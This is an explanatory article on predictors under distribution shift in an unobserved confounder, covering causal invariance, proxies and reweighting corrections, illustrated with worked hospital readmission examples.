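# Distribution shift in an unobserved confounder: what it does to predictors and what proxies can recover

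## What does it mean for a shift to act on an unobserved confounder?

Distribution shift is a difference between the population a predictor is trained on and the population it is used on. Most methods for handling it assume that the difference lies in something visible in the data, such as patients' ages or the frequency of a disease. The problem is harder when the populations differ in an unrecorded variable that influences both the predictor's inputs and the outcome (an unobserved confounder). The relation between inputs and outcome can then differ between the populations even though every causal mechanism is the same. Research on this case draws on causal inference, which has long dealt with unrecorded common causes, and on the machine learning field of domain adaptation, which studies how to carry a predictor from a population with known outcomes to one without them.

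### A model that moves between hospitals

The setting and its usual example come from two papers by largely the same group. The first is a 2022 workshop paper by Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies*. The second is a fuller treatment by Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022, cited in later papers by its publication year, 2023). In the example, a team trains a disease-prediction model on patients at hospital P and wants to use it at hospital Q. Both hospitals have health records, but only P has data on which patients turned out to have the disease.

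The patients of hospital P are the source population, which supplies the labelled training data (inputs with their outcomes). The patients of hospital Q are the target population, on which the predictor will be used. X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P and Q also denote the probability distributions in the two populations, so P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among source patients with given inputs. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, fits one predictor to minimise average error on the source data. With enough data this gives P(Y|X), but predicting outcomes at hospital Q requires Q(Y|X).

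Now suppose that the two hospitals serve patients with different incomes and that neither records income. Kusner and colleagues point out that social conditions affect how a patient is diagnosed, which changes how Y depends on X, and how often a patient can get to the hospital, which changes how X depends on Y. Income is then a hidden confounder U, an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome.

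Such gaps are common in real records. *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* (Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 12 million American adults in a national database. Only 11.2 to 31.5 per cent of patients had recorded answers to individual questions about money, food, housing, transport and partner violence, depending on the question and the patient's racial or ethnic group. Nearly all patients had neighbourhood scores of social vulnerability, which come from their addresses.

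Predictive relations also appear to differ between hospitals, even neighbouring ones. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, trained models at four Boston hospitals within one health system. The average F1-score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.661 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.616 at the others. A longer stay was associated with lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital but higher odds at two of the others. The results barely changed when Ren and colleagues added four socioeconomic predictors based on insurance and postcode. Different discharge practices could also produce this pattern, so it does not prove that there is a socioeconomic confounder.

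### Causal graphs and the variables in them

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The causal parents of the outcome Y are its direct causes, the variables with arrows into it. If a shift does not change the mechanism that produces Y, the distribution of Y given all its causal parents stays the same, as Zuo and Wang (2026) explain in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. But a hidden confounder is itself a parent of Y, so that guarantee does not hold for a predictor that uses only the recorded parents.

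The graph also determines which variables carry information about one another. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, set out the rules through three small patterns:

- **Chain, X → C → Y.** X and Y vary together, but among patients with the same C, knowing X adds nothing about Y.
- **Fork, X ← U → Y.** Income makes symptoms and outcomes vary together even if neither affects the other. Among patients with the same income the association disappears.
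- **Collider, X → Y ← U.** X and U can be unrelated in the population at large and yet become related among patients with the same outcome.

Fixing the middle variable therefore blocks a path through a chain or a fork and opens a path through a collider. Papers in this field usually also assume that the data contain exactly the independences that the graph implies.

Since U is missing from the data, methods for latent shift lean on other variables. A proxy, W, is an observed, noisy indicator of U that carries no other information about the remaining variables. In the graph, the only arrow at W comes from U. Kusner and colleagues suggest the region where a patient lives as a proxy for income. Another example, which Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) take up in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, concerns the effect of a social services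 programme on children's cognitive ability: the confounder is socioeconomic status, and the proxies are the father's occupation and the family's income. (Prashant and colleagues write Z for the confounder and S for the proxy. Letters clash throughout this literature.)

"No other information" is a strong condition. If a poor district is also far from any clinic, living there may affect a patient's outcome regardless of income, in which case region is not a clean proxy for income. As Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge, researchers usually can't check the condition in the data, because it concerns patients who share a value of U, and U is unobserved.

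A concept, C, is an observed variable through which all the direct influence of X on Y passes. In the hospital example, X might be raw data such as temperature and blood cultures, and C might be a physician's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a knee X-ray as X, where the concepts are the clinical features that link the image to the severity of the disease. Among patients with the same U and C, the image adds nothing to a prediction of Y.

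### Covariate shift, label shift and latent shift

If P and Q could differ in any way, we could not use data from hospital P to learn about hospital Q. Every adaptation method therefore assumes that something is the same in both.

| Kind of shift | Causal graph | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | U → X → Y | Distribution of X | Distribution of Y given X |
| Label shift | U → Y → X | Distribution of Y | Distribution of X given Y |
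| Latent shift | U → X, U → Y and X → Y (or Y → X) | Distribution of U | Distribution of all observed variables given U |

A smoking ban is an example of covariate shift in Storkey's chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). The ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits. An epidemic can produce label shift if more people fall ill and the illness causes the same symptoms as before. In both cases, U can be whatever made the populations differ, and it does no harm because it directly affects only one of the two variables.

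Covariate shift and label shift are special cases of latent shift, with arrows removed. To see this, write the target relation as an average over the groups that U defines:

Q(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, U=u) · Q(U=u|X)

Under latent shift, the first factor is the same in both populations, so we write it with P, but the second generally differs. If we remove the arrow U → Y, the outcome no longer depends on U among patients with the same X, so the first factor equals P(Y|X) for every u. Because the weights add up to one, the sum reduces to P(Y|X), which is the case of covariate shift.

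Kusner and colleagues draw the graph with each causal direction between X and Y. Label shift requires the one in which the outcome Y causes the inputs X, as a disease causes symptoms. Deleting U → X from that graph leaves U → Y → X, and the same argument with X and Y exchanged gives Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). When a concept C sits between X and Y, the arrow from U to C must also be deleted, since otherwise U would still affect the last variable in the chain through C.

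### The latent shift assumption

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume that the distribution of the hidden confounder U differs between source and target, P(U) ≠ Q(U), but that P(V|U) = Q(V|U) for every set of variables V drawn from W, X, C and Y. Because V can be the full set, the relations among the observed variables given U also stay the same, so P(Y|X,U) = Q(Y|X,U).

This is a strong assumption, because it requires two patients with the same value of U to have the same chances of every symptom, diagnosis and outcome at either hospital. A new treatment at hospital Q would violate it, as would a laboratory that measures blood differently or staff who record addresses less carefully. The assumption does allow the mix of patients to change by any amount.

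Even so, a change in the mix alone will generally shift the distributions of X, of Y, of X given Y and of Y given X all at once. Reddy and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight benchmark datasets on subjects such as income, food stamps and hospital readmission. They used a measure that is zero when a distribution does not vary between environments, and reported values above zero for all four distributions in every dataset. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding. The estimates warrant caution, because in theory the values for X given Y and for Y must add up to the same total as the values for X and for Y given X, yet in the readmission data the totals are 0.175 and 2.129. Even exact figures would not establish hidden confounding, because a change in the mechanisms themselves can also shift all four distributions.

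A second condition, which Tsai and colleagues call positivity, is that any value of U that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. That is, if Q(u) > 0, then P(u) > 0. This is needed because if hospital P never treated a patient from some group, its records contain no data on how inputs and outcomes are related in that group. The source may, however, contain groups that the target lacks.

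Storkey described this idea earlier under the name "mixture component shift", in which each observation comes from one of several unknown sources, and the proportions of the sources change while the behaviour of each stays fixed. In 2022, Kusner and colleagues added a way to adapt the predictor with a concept and a proxy. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same assumption outside medicine, to drones from different manufacturers, where the hidden variable is manufacturing quality and the proxy is an expert's rough inspection.

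### A binary example

An invented example with binary variables shows how large the effect can be. Let U=1 mean that a patient struggles to pay for basic needs, X=1 that the patient has severe symptoms at the first visit, and Y=1 that the patient returns for follow-up treatment.

| | U=1 (struggles to pay) | U=0 (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of target patients | 0.9 | 0.1 |
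| Chance of severe symptoms (X=1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of return with severe symptoms (Y=1 when X=1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance of return without severe symptoms (Y=1 when X=0) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The change in U from 0.1 to 0.9 matches the largest shift in the simulations of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Both groups occur in both hospitals, so the support condition holds.

Among 1,000 source patients, 100 struggle to pay. Of those 100, 80 have severe symptoms, and 24 of the 80 return. Of the other 900 patients, 360 have severe symptoms, and 324 of the 360 return. Altogether, 348 of the 440 patients with severe symptoms return, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.791.

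Among 1,000 target patients, 900 struggle to pay. Of these, 720 have severe symptoms, and 216 of those return. Of the other 100 patients, 40 have severe symptoms, and 36 of those return. In total, 252 of the 760 patients with severe symptoms return, so Q(Y=1|X=1) = 0.332.

Only the mix of U has changed. Written as weighted averages, the two results use the same group rates, 0.3 and 0.9:

- Source: 0.182 × 0.3 + 0.818 × 0.9 = 0.791
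- Target: 0.947 × 0.3 + 0.053 × 0.9 = 0.332

A source-trained model that predicts every patient with severe symptoms will return would be right about four times in five at hospital P but only about one time in three at hospital Q, so this is not covariate shift. It is not label shift either, because the share of returning patients who have severe symptoms rises from 0.561 in the source to 0.84 in the target. Someone who knew each source patient's group and how the group shares had changed could reweight the groups to get the target return rate among patients with severe symptoms, which is 0.332.

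The hospitals do not know the groups, so their data may not determine the answer. A quantity is identified when the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Rahiminasab and colleagues call such a quantity point-identified, as opposed to set-identified, which means that several answers fit the same data.

With only X and Y from the source and X from the target, Q(Y|X) is not identified, because a second world could produce the same data. In that world, money troubles affect symptoms exactly as before but have no further effect on whether patients return. Patients with severe symptoms return with probability 0.791 and everyone else with probability 0.486, which is each group's overall rate in the source. Hospital P's records of symptoms and returns would look the same, and so would hospital Q's records, with severe symptoms in 76 per cent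 of patients. But the correct prediction for a target patient with severe symptoms would be 0.791 instead of 0.332. More data of this kind could not show which world the hospitals are in, but a proxy in the source records, such as a patient's neighbourhood, could. Among patients with equally severe symptoms, neighbourhood would help to predict return in the original example but not in the second world.

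## Why do predictors built on the outcome's causes lose their guarantee?

Some inputs cause the outcome and others only occur alongside it. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer at any hospital, but a link between cancer and one brand of scanner may exist only where staff send the sickest patients to that scanner. This suggests that a predictor will work better in new settings if it uses only the outcome's causal parents. Under certain conditions, such a causal predictor has a mathematical guarantee. A shift in a hidden confounder violates those conditions, and the causal predictor can then make larger errors than one trained in the ordinary way.

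### The guarantee and its conditions

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues proved the standard result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015). They call a set of inputs S invariant if the distribution of Y given S is the same in every training population. If it is also the same in the target, a regression of Y on S alone minimises the worst-case squared error over all target populations that share this distribution, however much they differ otherwise.

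In the linear case, for example, Y is a weighted sum of the inputs in S plus independent noise with variance σ², so the regression on S has error σ² in every allowed population. A predictor that also uses other inputs may do better in some of these populations. But in others the additional inputs are pure noise and its error is at least σ², so its worst-case error is no smaller than that of the regression on S.

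The causal parents of Y are one candidate for S. Suppose that the populations differ only through interventions, which change the mechanisms behind particular variables, and that no intervention changes the mechanism behind Y. Then the full set of parents is invariant. The guarantee for the causal predictor therefore has two main conditions: the data must record every causal parent of Y, and the mechanism that produces Y from those parents must be the same in every population. The guarantee then allows the inputs to shift by any amount.

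Researchers can test invariance across the training populations but not in a target population that has no labelled data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that proving anything useful about an unseen population requires an assumption of this kind.

They also compared average errors in an example with one extra input, an effect of Y, where the strength of that effect varies at random between populations. If the strength averages zero, ordinary regression on all inputs does no better on average than regression on the parents. If the average is not zero, regression on the parents is guaranteed a lower average error only when the strength varies enough, so the causal predictor's advantage depends on large shifts even when every parent is observed.

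A later result seems to remove the need to record every parent. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow a hidden confounder. In their model Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is everything else that affects Y, including the confounder. The mean squared error of any predictor g is then a sum of three terms:

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

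The first term measures how far g departs from the causal function f. The second does not depend on g. The third can be negative if X carries information about ξ, which is how a non-causal predictor can have a lower error than f under confounding. An intervention that makes X independent of the confounder removes the third term, and the best choice is then g = f. The causal function has error E[ξ²] under every intervention on X, so it has the smallest worst-case error whenever the possible shifts include one that makes X independent of the confounder.

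So the guarantee can hold even with a hidden confounder. But Christiansen and colleagues consider only interventions on X and on external variables that influence it, and the confounder's distribution has to stay fixed so that E[ξ²] is constant. Latent shift violates this condition because it changes only the confounder's distribution.

### What moves when a parent is missing

Let X now stand for the recorded parents and U for the missing one. As in the hospital example, P(Y|X) is an average of P(Y|X, U=u) with weights P(U=u|X), and a latent shift changes only the weights. By Bayes' rule, each weight is proportional to P(X|U=u) · P(U=u), so the weights change when P(U) changes, even though P(X|U) stays fixed.

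At both hospitals in the example, severe symptoms are twice as common among patients who struggle to pay (0.8 against 0.4). The odds that a patient struggles to pay are 1 to 9 at hospital P and 9 to 1 at hospital Q. Among patients with severe symptoms, the odds are therefore twice as high, 2 to 9 at P and 18 to 1 at Q, which gives the weights of 0.182 and 0.947 used earlier.

An unobserved parent of the outcome can break the guarantee even if it is not a confounder. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) gives a minimal example in which Y = X + U + noise, with X and U independent. The average outcome at X = x is x plus the mean of U, so if that mean differs between two populations, the relation between Y and its recorded parent X differs too.

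### Why removing confounding bias does not help

An analyst might suspect that the trouble lies in confounding at hospital P, and that an unbiased estimate of the effect of X would carry over to hospital Q. Causal inference has a notation for the unbiased quantity. P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is the probability that a patient returns if something gave every patient severe symptoms, whatever their income. To compute it, we weight the group return rates by each group's share of the whole population, instead of its share among patients who happen to have severe symptoms:

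- Source: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84
- Target: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

Confounding bias at hospital P is small, since the ordinary return rate among patients with severe symptoms is 0.791 and the unbiased figure is 0.84. The change from 0.84 to 0.36 is about ten times as large. Even a perfect adjustment for income at hospital P would give the wrong number for hospital Q, because it averages over hospital P's incomes.

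The correction even makes predictions for target patients somewhat less accurate overall. For those with severe symptoms, the right probability is 0.332, and the causal predictor's 0.84 is further from it than the 0.791 from ordinary training. For those without severe symptoms, the right probability is 0.2, and the causal predictor's unbiased source estimate of 0.46 is slightly closer than the 0.486 from ordinary training. Over all target patients, the average squared distance from the right probability is 0.21 for the causal predictor and 0.18 for ordinary training.

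The target's own do-probability of 0.36 is also not quite the right prediction. Severe symptoms are a sign of money troubles, and a predictor should use that information. The do-probability leaves it out because it is the probability of the outcome when symptoms are imposed rather than observed.

How much the causal relation changes depends on how U affects Y. If U adds to the outcome, so that Y = f(X) + h(U) + noise, the average outcome with X set to x is f(x) plus the average of h(U). A shift in U then raises or lowers every causal prediction by the same amount, and the effect of X on Y stays the same.

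If U changes how strongly X affects the outcome (an interaction), a shift in the distribution of U also changes the average effect of X. In the hospital example, severe symptoms raise the chance of return by 0.2 for patients who struggle to pay and by 0.4 for the others. The average effect is 0.38 at hospital P but 0.22 at hospital Q, and changing a model's intercept cannot correct for that difference.

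### A linear example

To see which kind of shift the guarantee covers, let X = U + v and Y = X + U + e, where U, v and e are independent. In the source, each has mean zero and variance one. Raising X by one raises Y by one, so the causal predictor is X.

Ordinary regression gives a steeper slope because a high X also tends to come with a high U. The covariance of X and Y is 3 and the variance of X is 2, so the source regression predicts 1.5X. The table gives the mean squared error of both predictors in the source and after two shifts.

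| Population | Source regression (1.5X) | Causal predictor (X) | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of U moves from 0 to 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| X takes values independent of U, with mean 0 and variance 16 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

After the shift in U, the causal predictor's error, Y − X = U + e, has mean 2 and variance 2, so its mean square is 4 + 2 = 6. The source regression's error, Y − 1.5X = 0.5U − 0.5v + e, has mean 1 and variance 1.5, so its mean square is 2.5. The source regression has a smaller error because X rises along with U, and its steeper slope captures part of the resulting change in Y. The best predictor after the shift is 1.5X + 1. If the mean of U moves by m instead of 2, the mean squared errors are 1.5 + m²/4 for the source regression and 2 + m² for the causal predictor, so the gap between them widens as the shift grows.

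In the last row, X no longer carries information about U, so the steeper slope adds error, and the added error grows with the spread of X. The causal predictor's error stays at 2, as guaranteed.

The guarantee fails because of the E[ξ²] term in the three-term formula of Christiansen and colleagues, where ξ = U + e. This term is 2 in the source and stays at 2 under any intervention on X. When the mean of U shifts by 2, the term rises to 6, and the causal predictor's mean squared error rises by the same amount. The guarantee therefore covers interventions on X but not shifts in U.

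The predictor 2X, by contrast, is robust to shifts in the mean of U. Its error is Y − 2X = e − v, which does not contain U, so its mean squared error stays at 2 however far the mean of U moves. For a linear predictor with any other slope, the mean squared error grows without limit as that mean moves. But in the last row of the table, 2X would have a mean squared error of 18. A predictor that is robust to one kind of shift can therefore be fragile under another, and calling a predictor "causal" does not tell us which kind will occur.

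If the variance of U rises from 1 to 4 while its mean stays at zero, the best predictor changes from 1.5X to 1.8X, even though U has a purely additive effect and the causal effect of X remains 1. If an intervention instead adds a constant a to everyone's X but leaves the link with U in place, the source regression has error 1.5 + a²/4 and the causal predictor has error 2. The causal predictor is therefore more accurate only if a exceeds about 1.4 in size. Ordinary training also does better under small shifts in the inputs, and methods designed to be robust only to bounded shifts make use of this.

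### Why a search for invariant inputs can find nothing

Analysts often do not know which inputs are causes. Invariant causal prediction (Peters et al., 2016) is meant to identify them using several training populations. It tests whether the distribution of Y given each subset of the inputs is the same in all the populations, then returns the inputs common to every subset that passes. If the data include all of Y's parents, the set of parents should pass, so the result should contain only parents.

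When the distribution of a hidden parent shifts, the recorded parents fail the test. Christiansen and Peters report that the method then often returns the empty set, which they describe as uninformative but not incorrect.

An example from Zuo and Wang shows how every subset can fail. In this report's letters, the outcome is Y = X₁ + U + noise, where X₁ is a recorded parent and U a hidden one. A second input, X₂ = U − X₁ + noise, has no effect on Y but carries information about U. All the variables are normally distributed with variance one, apart from X₂ and Y, which the equations determine. If μ is the mean of U in a given population, the average outcome is

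- X₁ + μ, given X₁ alone
- (3X₁ + X₂ + μ)/2, given both inputs

Both expressions contain μ, and so do the averages given X₂ alone or given nothing. When μ differs between the training populations, no subset is invariant, so a method that requires invariance can only predict the overall mean. In this example, that is worse in every population than using X₁. The same failure occurred in a bike-sharing study by Zuo and Wang. The second expression is half as sensitive to μ because X₂ partly stands in for the hidden cause.

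Christiansen and Peters looked for a weaker kind of invariance. The distribution of Y given the recorded parents and U is still the same everywhere, so one could search for sets of inputs that are invariant given some hidden variable. Without limits on that variable, the search again identifies no inputs. For any set of inputs, one can invent a hidden variable that takes a new value for every observation, which makes the set pass trivially. Every set then passes, including the empty one, so no input is common to all of them.

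They therefore assume that the hidden variable has only a few values. The distribution of Y given its recorded parents is then a mixture of a few components that are the same in all populations, and only their proportions vary. For numerical outcomes, they model each component as a separate linear regression and test whether the regressions agree across populations. In simulations, this method was better at finding causes than existing methods. It would not work as it stands for a yes-or-no outcome like the hospital example's, because a mixture of two return rates is itself a single return rate. Even a researcher who knows the components needs the target population's proportions to make predictions there.

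Other methods look for invariance in what a flexible model learns instead of selecting inputs one by one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features of the inputs for which a single predictor is optimal in all training populations. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in error between the populations. According to Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, causal predictors have these properties only if the data record every driver of the outcome that may change.

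In the linear example, 1.5X does better in the source than the causal predictor X, so a search for a predictor that is optimal everywhere excludes X. The error of X also rises from 2 to 6 when the mean of U moves, so a search for one with equal errors everywhere excludes it too.

Bellot and van der Schaar ran a simulation with two inputs whose causal coefficients are 0 and 1. Ordinary training estimated them as 0.91 and −1.02, IRM as 0.75 and −0.76, and REx as 0.14 and 0.62. These figures warrant some caution because the printed equations make Y zero for everyone once the confounder is switched on, so the simulation must have differed from them. Reddy and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation where the populations differed in the mean of U. The outcome rose with X inside each population but fell with X in the pooled data, and both ordinary regression and methods such as IRM and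 REx learned the falling relation.

Bellot and van der Schaar propose a different invariance, which requires the slope of the error with respect to the causal coefficients to be the same in all populations but does not require those coefficients to minimise error. For the causal predictor in the linear example, this means the average of X(Y − X) must be constant. That average is 1 in the source and remains 1 if only the variance of v changes, but it becomes 5 if the mean of U moves by 2. In this example, the invariance therefore holds with a hidden confounder only if the confounder's own distribution does not change. Their method balances the invariance against ordinary error rather than enforcing it strictly, which yields predictors between the causal one and the one produced by ordinary training.

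### Causal predictors on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal rule on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several populations, such as racial groups in a diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort each task's input features into groups. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome and are hard to explain as its effects. A wider "arguably causal" group adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, or that both influence it and are influenced by it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status.

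They then trained about 42,000 models on these groups of features and measured accuracy in both the training populations and new ones. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate in both, within the margin of error. In 7 tasks, the all-feature models also lost significantly less accuracy in new populations than the causal models did. Some features were clearly effects of the outcome in 5 tasks, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new populations in all 5.

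Methods that search for causes or invariance did not make the approach work. In the 8 tasks with enough training populations, IRM, REx and three related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one causal parent in only 1 of the 6 tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

The comparison is partly between large and small feature sets. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, only 5 of the 7,491 features were causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everybody. A predictor with so little information could do worse even if its relation to the outcome were perfectly stable. To check for mistakes in how they had sorted the features, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random feature subsets per task. Leaving features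 out helped only in a task about students' answers, where the omitted feature was the skill being tested. That skill is surely a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so the exception doesn't support the rule of predicting only from causes.

Nastl and Hardt do not think their findings contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in this type of data, and acknowledge that confounding may affect the relations between their causal features and the outcomes. Reddy and colleagues go further and attribute the findings to shifts in hidden confounders.

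Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal, such as race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations. They inferred that either the labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders. A third explanation is possible. In theory, the relation is stable only given all the parents together, so the outcome's relation to any one parent can also change simply because the distribution of the other recorded parents does.

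Hidden causes are therefore only one possible explanation. Machlanski and colleagues note that many of the non-causal features had a stable relation to the outcome, so a model would gain from using them. In their simulation, the all-feature model won when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome and lost when that relation reversed. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, likewise consider a benchmark informative about causal methods when this relation reverses or weakens enough. The causal mechanisms may also truly differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

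Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation, which is that if each population is a reweighted version of the others, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is the same in all of them. This is true when the weights depend only on the recorded inputs, but it fails under latent shift. Hospital Q's patients are a reweighted version of hospital P's, with weights that depend on income, but the best prediction for someone with severe symptoms changes from "will return" to "will not".

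A few labelled cases from the target would help to tell these situations apart. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied linear predictors trained on different candidate sets of inputs, some of which may be invariant. If the best candidate's target error is lower than the others' by at least Δ, the number of labelled target cases needed to identify it is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, given plenty of source data and a limited shift in the inputs. No procedure can reliably identify it with far fewer. Causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts, because they tend to make Δ large. But the best candidate may still predict poorly if the hidden confounder's distribution has shifted, and hospital Q has no labelled cases for choosing among the candidates.

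## Why do the usual corrections fail, and what is the right one?

A hospital without labelled cases can still correct its predictor if the source data include the confounder. Suppose hospital P asked its patients whether they struggled to pay for basic needs, but hospital Q never asks. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that this happens with sensitive demographic categories, which a team may collect for training but lack once the model is in use. The formula for this case also underlies some methods for when nobody recorded U.

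### The reweighting formula

Under latent shift the target relation is, as before, an average of the source's group rates:

Q(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, U=u) · Q(U=u|X)

The first factor comes from Hospital P's records. Applying Bayes' rule twice gives the second factor in terms of those records and the change in the group shares.

1. In the target, Q(U=u|X) = Q(X|U=u) · Q(U=u) / Q(X). Latent shift lets us replace Q(X|U=u) with P(X|U=u).
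2. In the source, P(X|U=u) = P(U=u|X) · P(X) / P(U=u).

Write w(u) for the ratio Q(U=u)/P(U=u). After these two steps, the weight of group u is P(U=u|X) · w(u), multiplied by P(X)/Q(X). That last factor is the same for every group, so we can drop it and rescale the weights to add up to one:

Q(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, U=u) · P(U=u|X) · w(u) / Σᵤ P(U=u|X) · w(u)

In the binary example, the share of patients who struggle to pay rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the weights are w(1) = 0.9/0.1 = 9 and w(0) = 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. Among source patients with severe symptoms, 0.182 struggle to pay and 0.818 do not. Multiplying these shares by the weights gives 1.636 and 0.091, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.947 and 0.053. The corrected prediction is 0.947 × 0.3 + 0.053 × 0.9 = 0.332, which is the true target rate.

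Only w depends on the target, so a team can adapt the same source model to a third hospital by estimating new weights, without retraining.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled inputs

The weights involve Q(U), and hospital Q has no data on U. Lipton, Wang and Smola solved the same problem for label shift, where the unknown is how common each outcome is in the target, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). In their example, a model trained on chest X-rays predicts pneumonia for 0.1 per cent of patients for months, and then for 5 per cent one week in January. The true rate need not be 5 per cent, because the model makes mistakes. But if pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, and we can use those error rates to work out the true rate from the 5 per cent.

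Write Ŷ for the model's predicted label. Then, for each possible prediction,

Q(Ŷ) = Σ_y P(Ŷ, Y=y) · Q(Y=y)/P(Y=y)

The left side comes from running the model on unlabelled target inputs. The probabilities P(Ŷ, Y=y) come from labelled source data and form the confusion matrix, which tabulates predictions against true labels. Each label adds one equation and one unknown ratio, so the solution is unique if the matrix is invertible. Every label that occurs in the target must also occur in the source.

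Alabdulmohsin and colleagues put U in the place of Y. For any summary f(X) of the inputs, such as a classifier's guess at the patient's group, Q(f(X)) = Σᵤ P(f(X), U=u) · w(u). With X itself as the summary, the binary example gives two equations:

- Severe symptoms: 0.76 = 0.08 · w(1) + 0.36 · w(0)
- No severe symptoms: 0.24 = 0.02 · w(1) + 0.54 · w(0)

The solution is w(1) = 9 and w(0) = 0.111, as required.

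The precision of the estimate depends on how well the inputs separate the groups. Here the equations reduce to Q(U=1) = (Q(X=1) − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4), so any sampling error in the share of severe symptoms is multiplied by 2.5. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of Q(U=1) is about 0.03. If severe symptoms occurred in 42 and 40 per cent of the two groups instead of 80 and 40, the error would be multiplied by 50. Similarly, the bound that Lipton and colleagues prove on the squared error grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

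The correction depends on the latent shift assumption. Suppose hospital Q has the same income mix as hospital P, but severe symptoms are more common at Q because other clinics refer their sickest patients there, so that 76 per cent of each income group has severe symptoms. The moment equations would still give weights of 9 and 0.111, and the corrected prediction would still be 0.332. The right answer would be 0.84, much closer to the uncorrected 0.791.

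The formula can also fail when the group shares stay the same. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study models that detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two sites. The site, U, affects both the wording of the notes and how common such mentions are. If one site supplied notes on high-risk patients for training and later switches to ordinary admissions, P(Y|U) changes. The weights w(u) may still all equal one, and then reweighting corrects nothing. Tan and colleagues instead aim for predictions that are independent of the site among notes with the same label. In their experiments, removing the correlation between site and label from the training data remained a strong baseline.

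### What the standard corrections give

Covariate shift adjustment weights each source patient by Q(X)/P(X), which is 1.727 for patients with severe symptoms and 0.429 for the rest. Patients with the same symptoms get the same weight, so the return rate among them does not change, and the prediction for severe symptoms remains 0.791.

Label shift adjustment weights each source patient by Q(Y)/P(Y). The overall return rate is 0.62 at hospital P and 0.30 at hospital Q, so the weights are 0.484 for patients who returned and 1.842 for those who did not. After rescaling, the prediction for severe symptoms is 0.498.

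But hospital Q does not know its return rate and would have to estimate it from X. At hospital P, 56.1 per cent of the patients who returned had severe symptoms, against 24.2 per cent of those who did not. Under label shift these figures also hold at hospital Q, so its share of severe symptoms would have to lie between them, but it is 76 per cent. Solving for the return rate anyway gives 1.62, which is impossible, so the label shift assumption is false.

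| Method | Prediction with severe symptoms | Prediction without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.486 |
| Covariate shift adjustment | 0.791 | 0.486 |
| Label shift adjustment, true return rates | 0.498 | 0.199 |
| Label shift adjustment, estimated rates, negative weight set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reweighting by U | 0.332 | 0.2 |
| True target rate | 0.332 | 0.2 |

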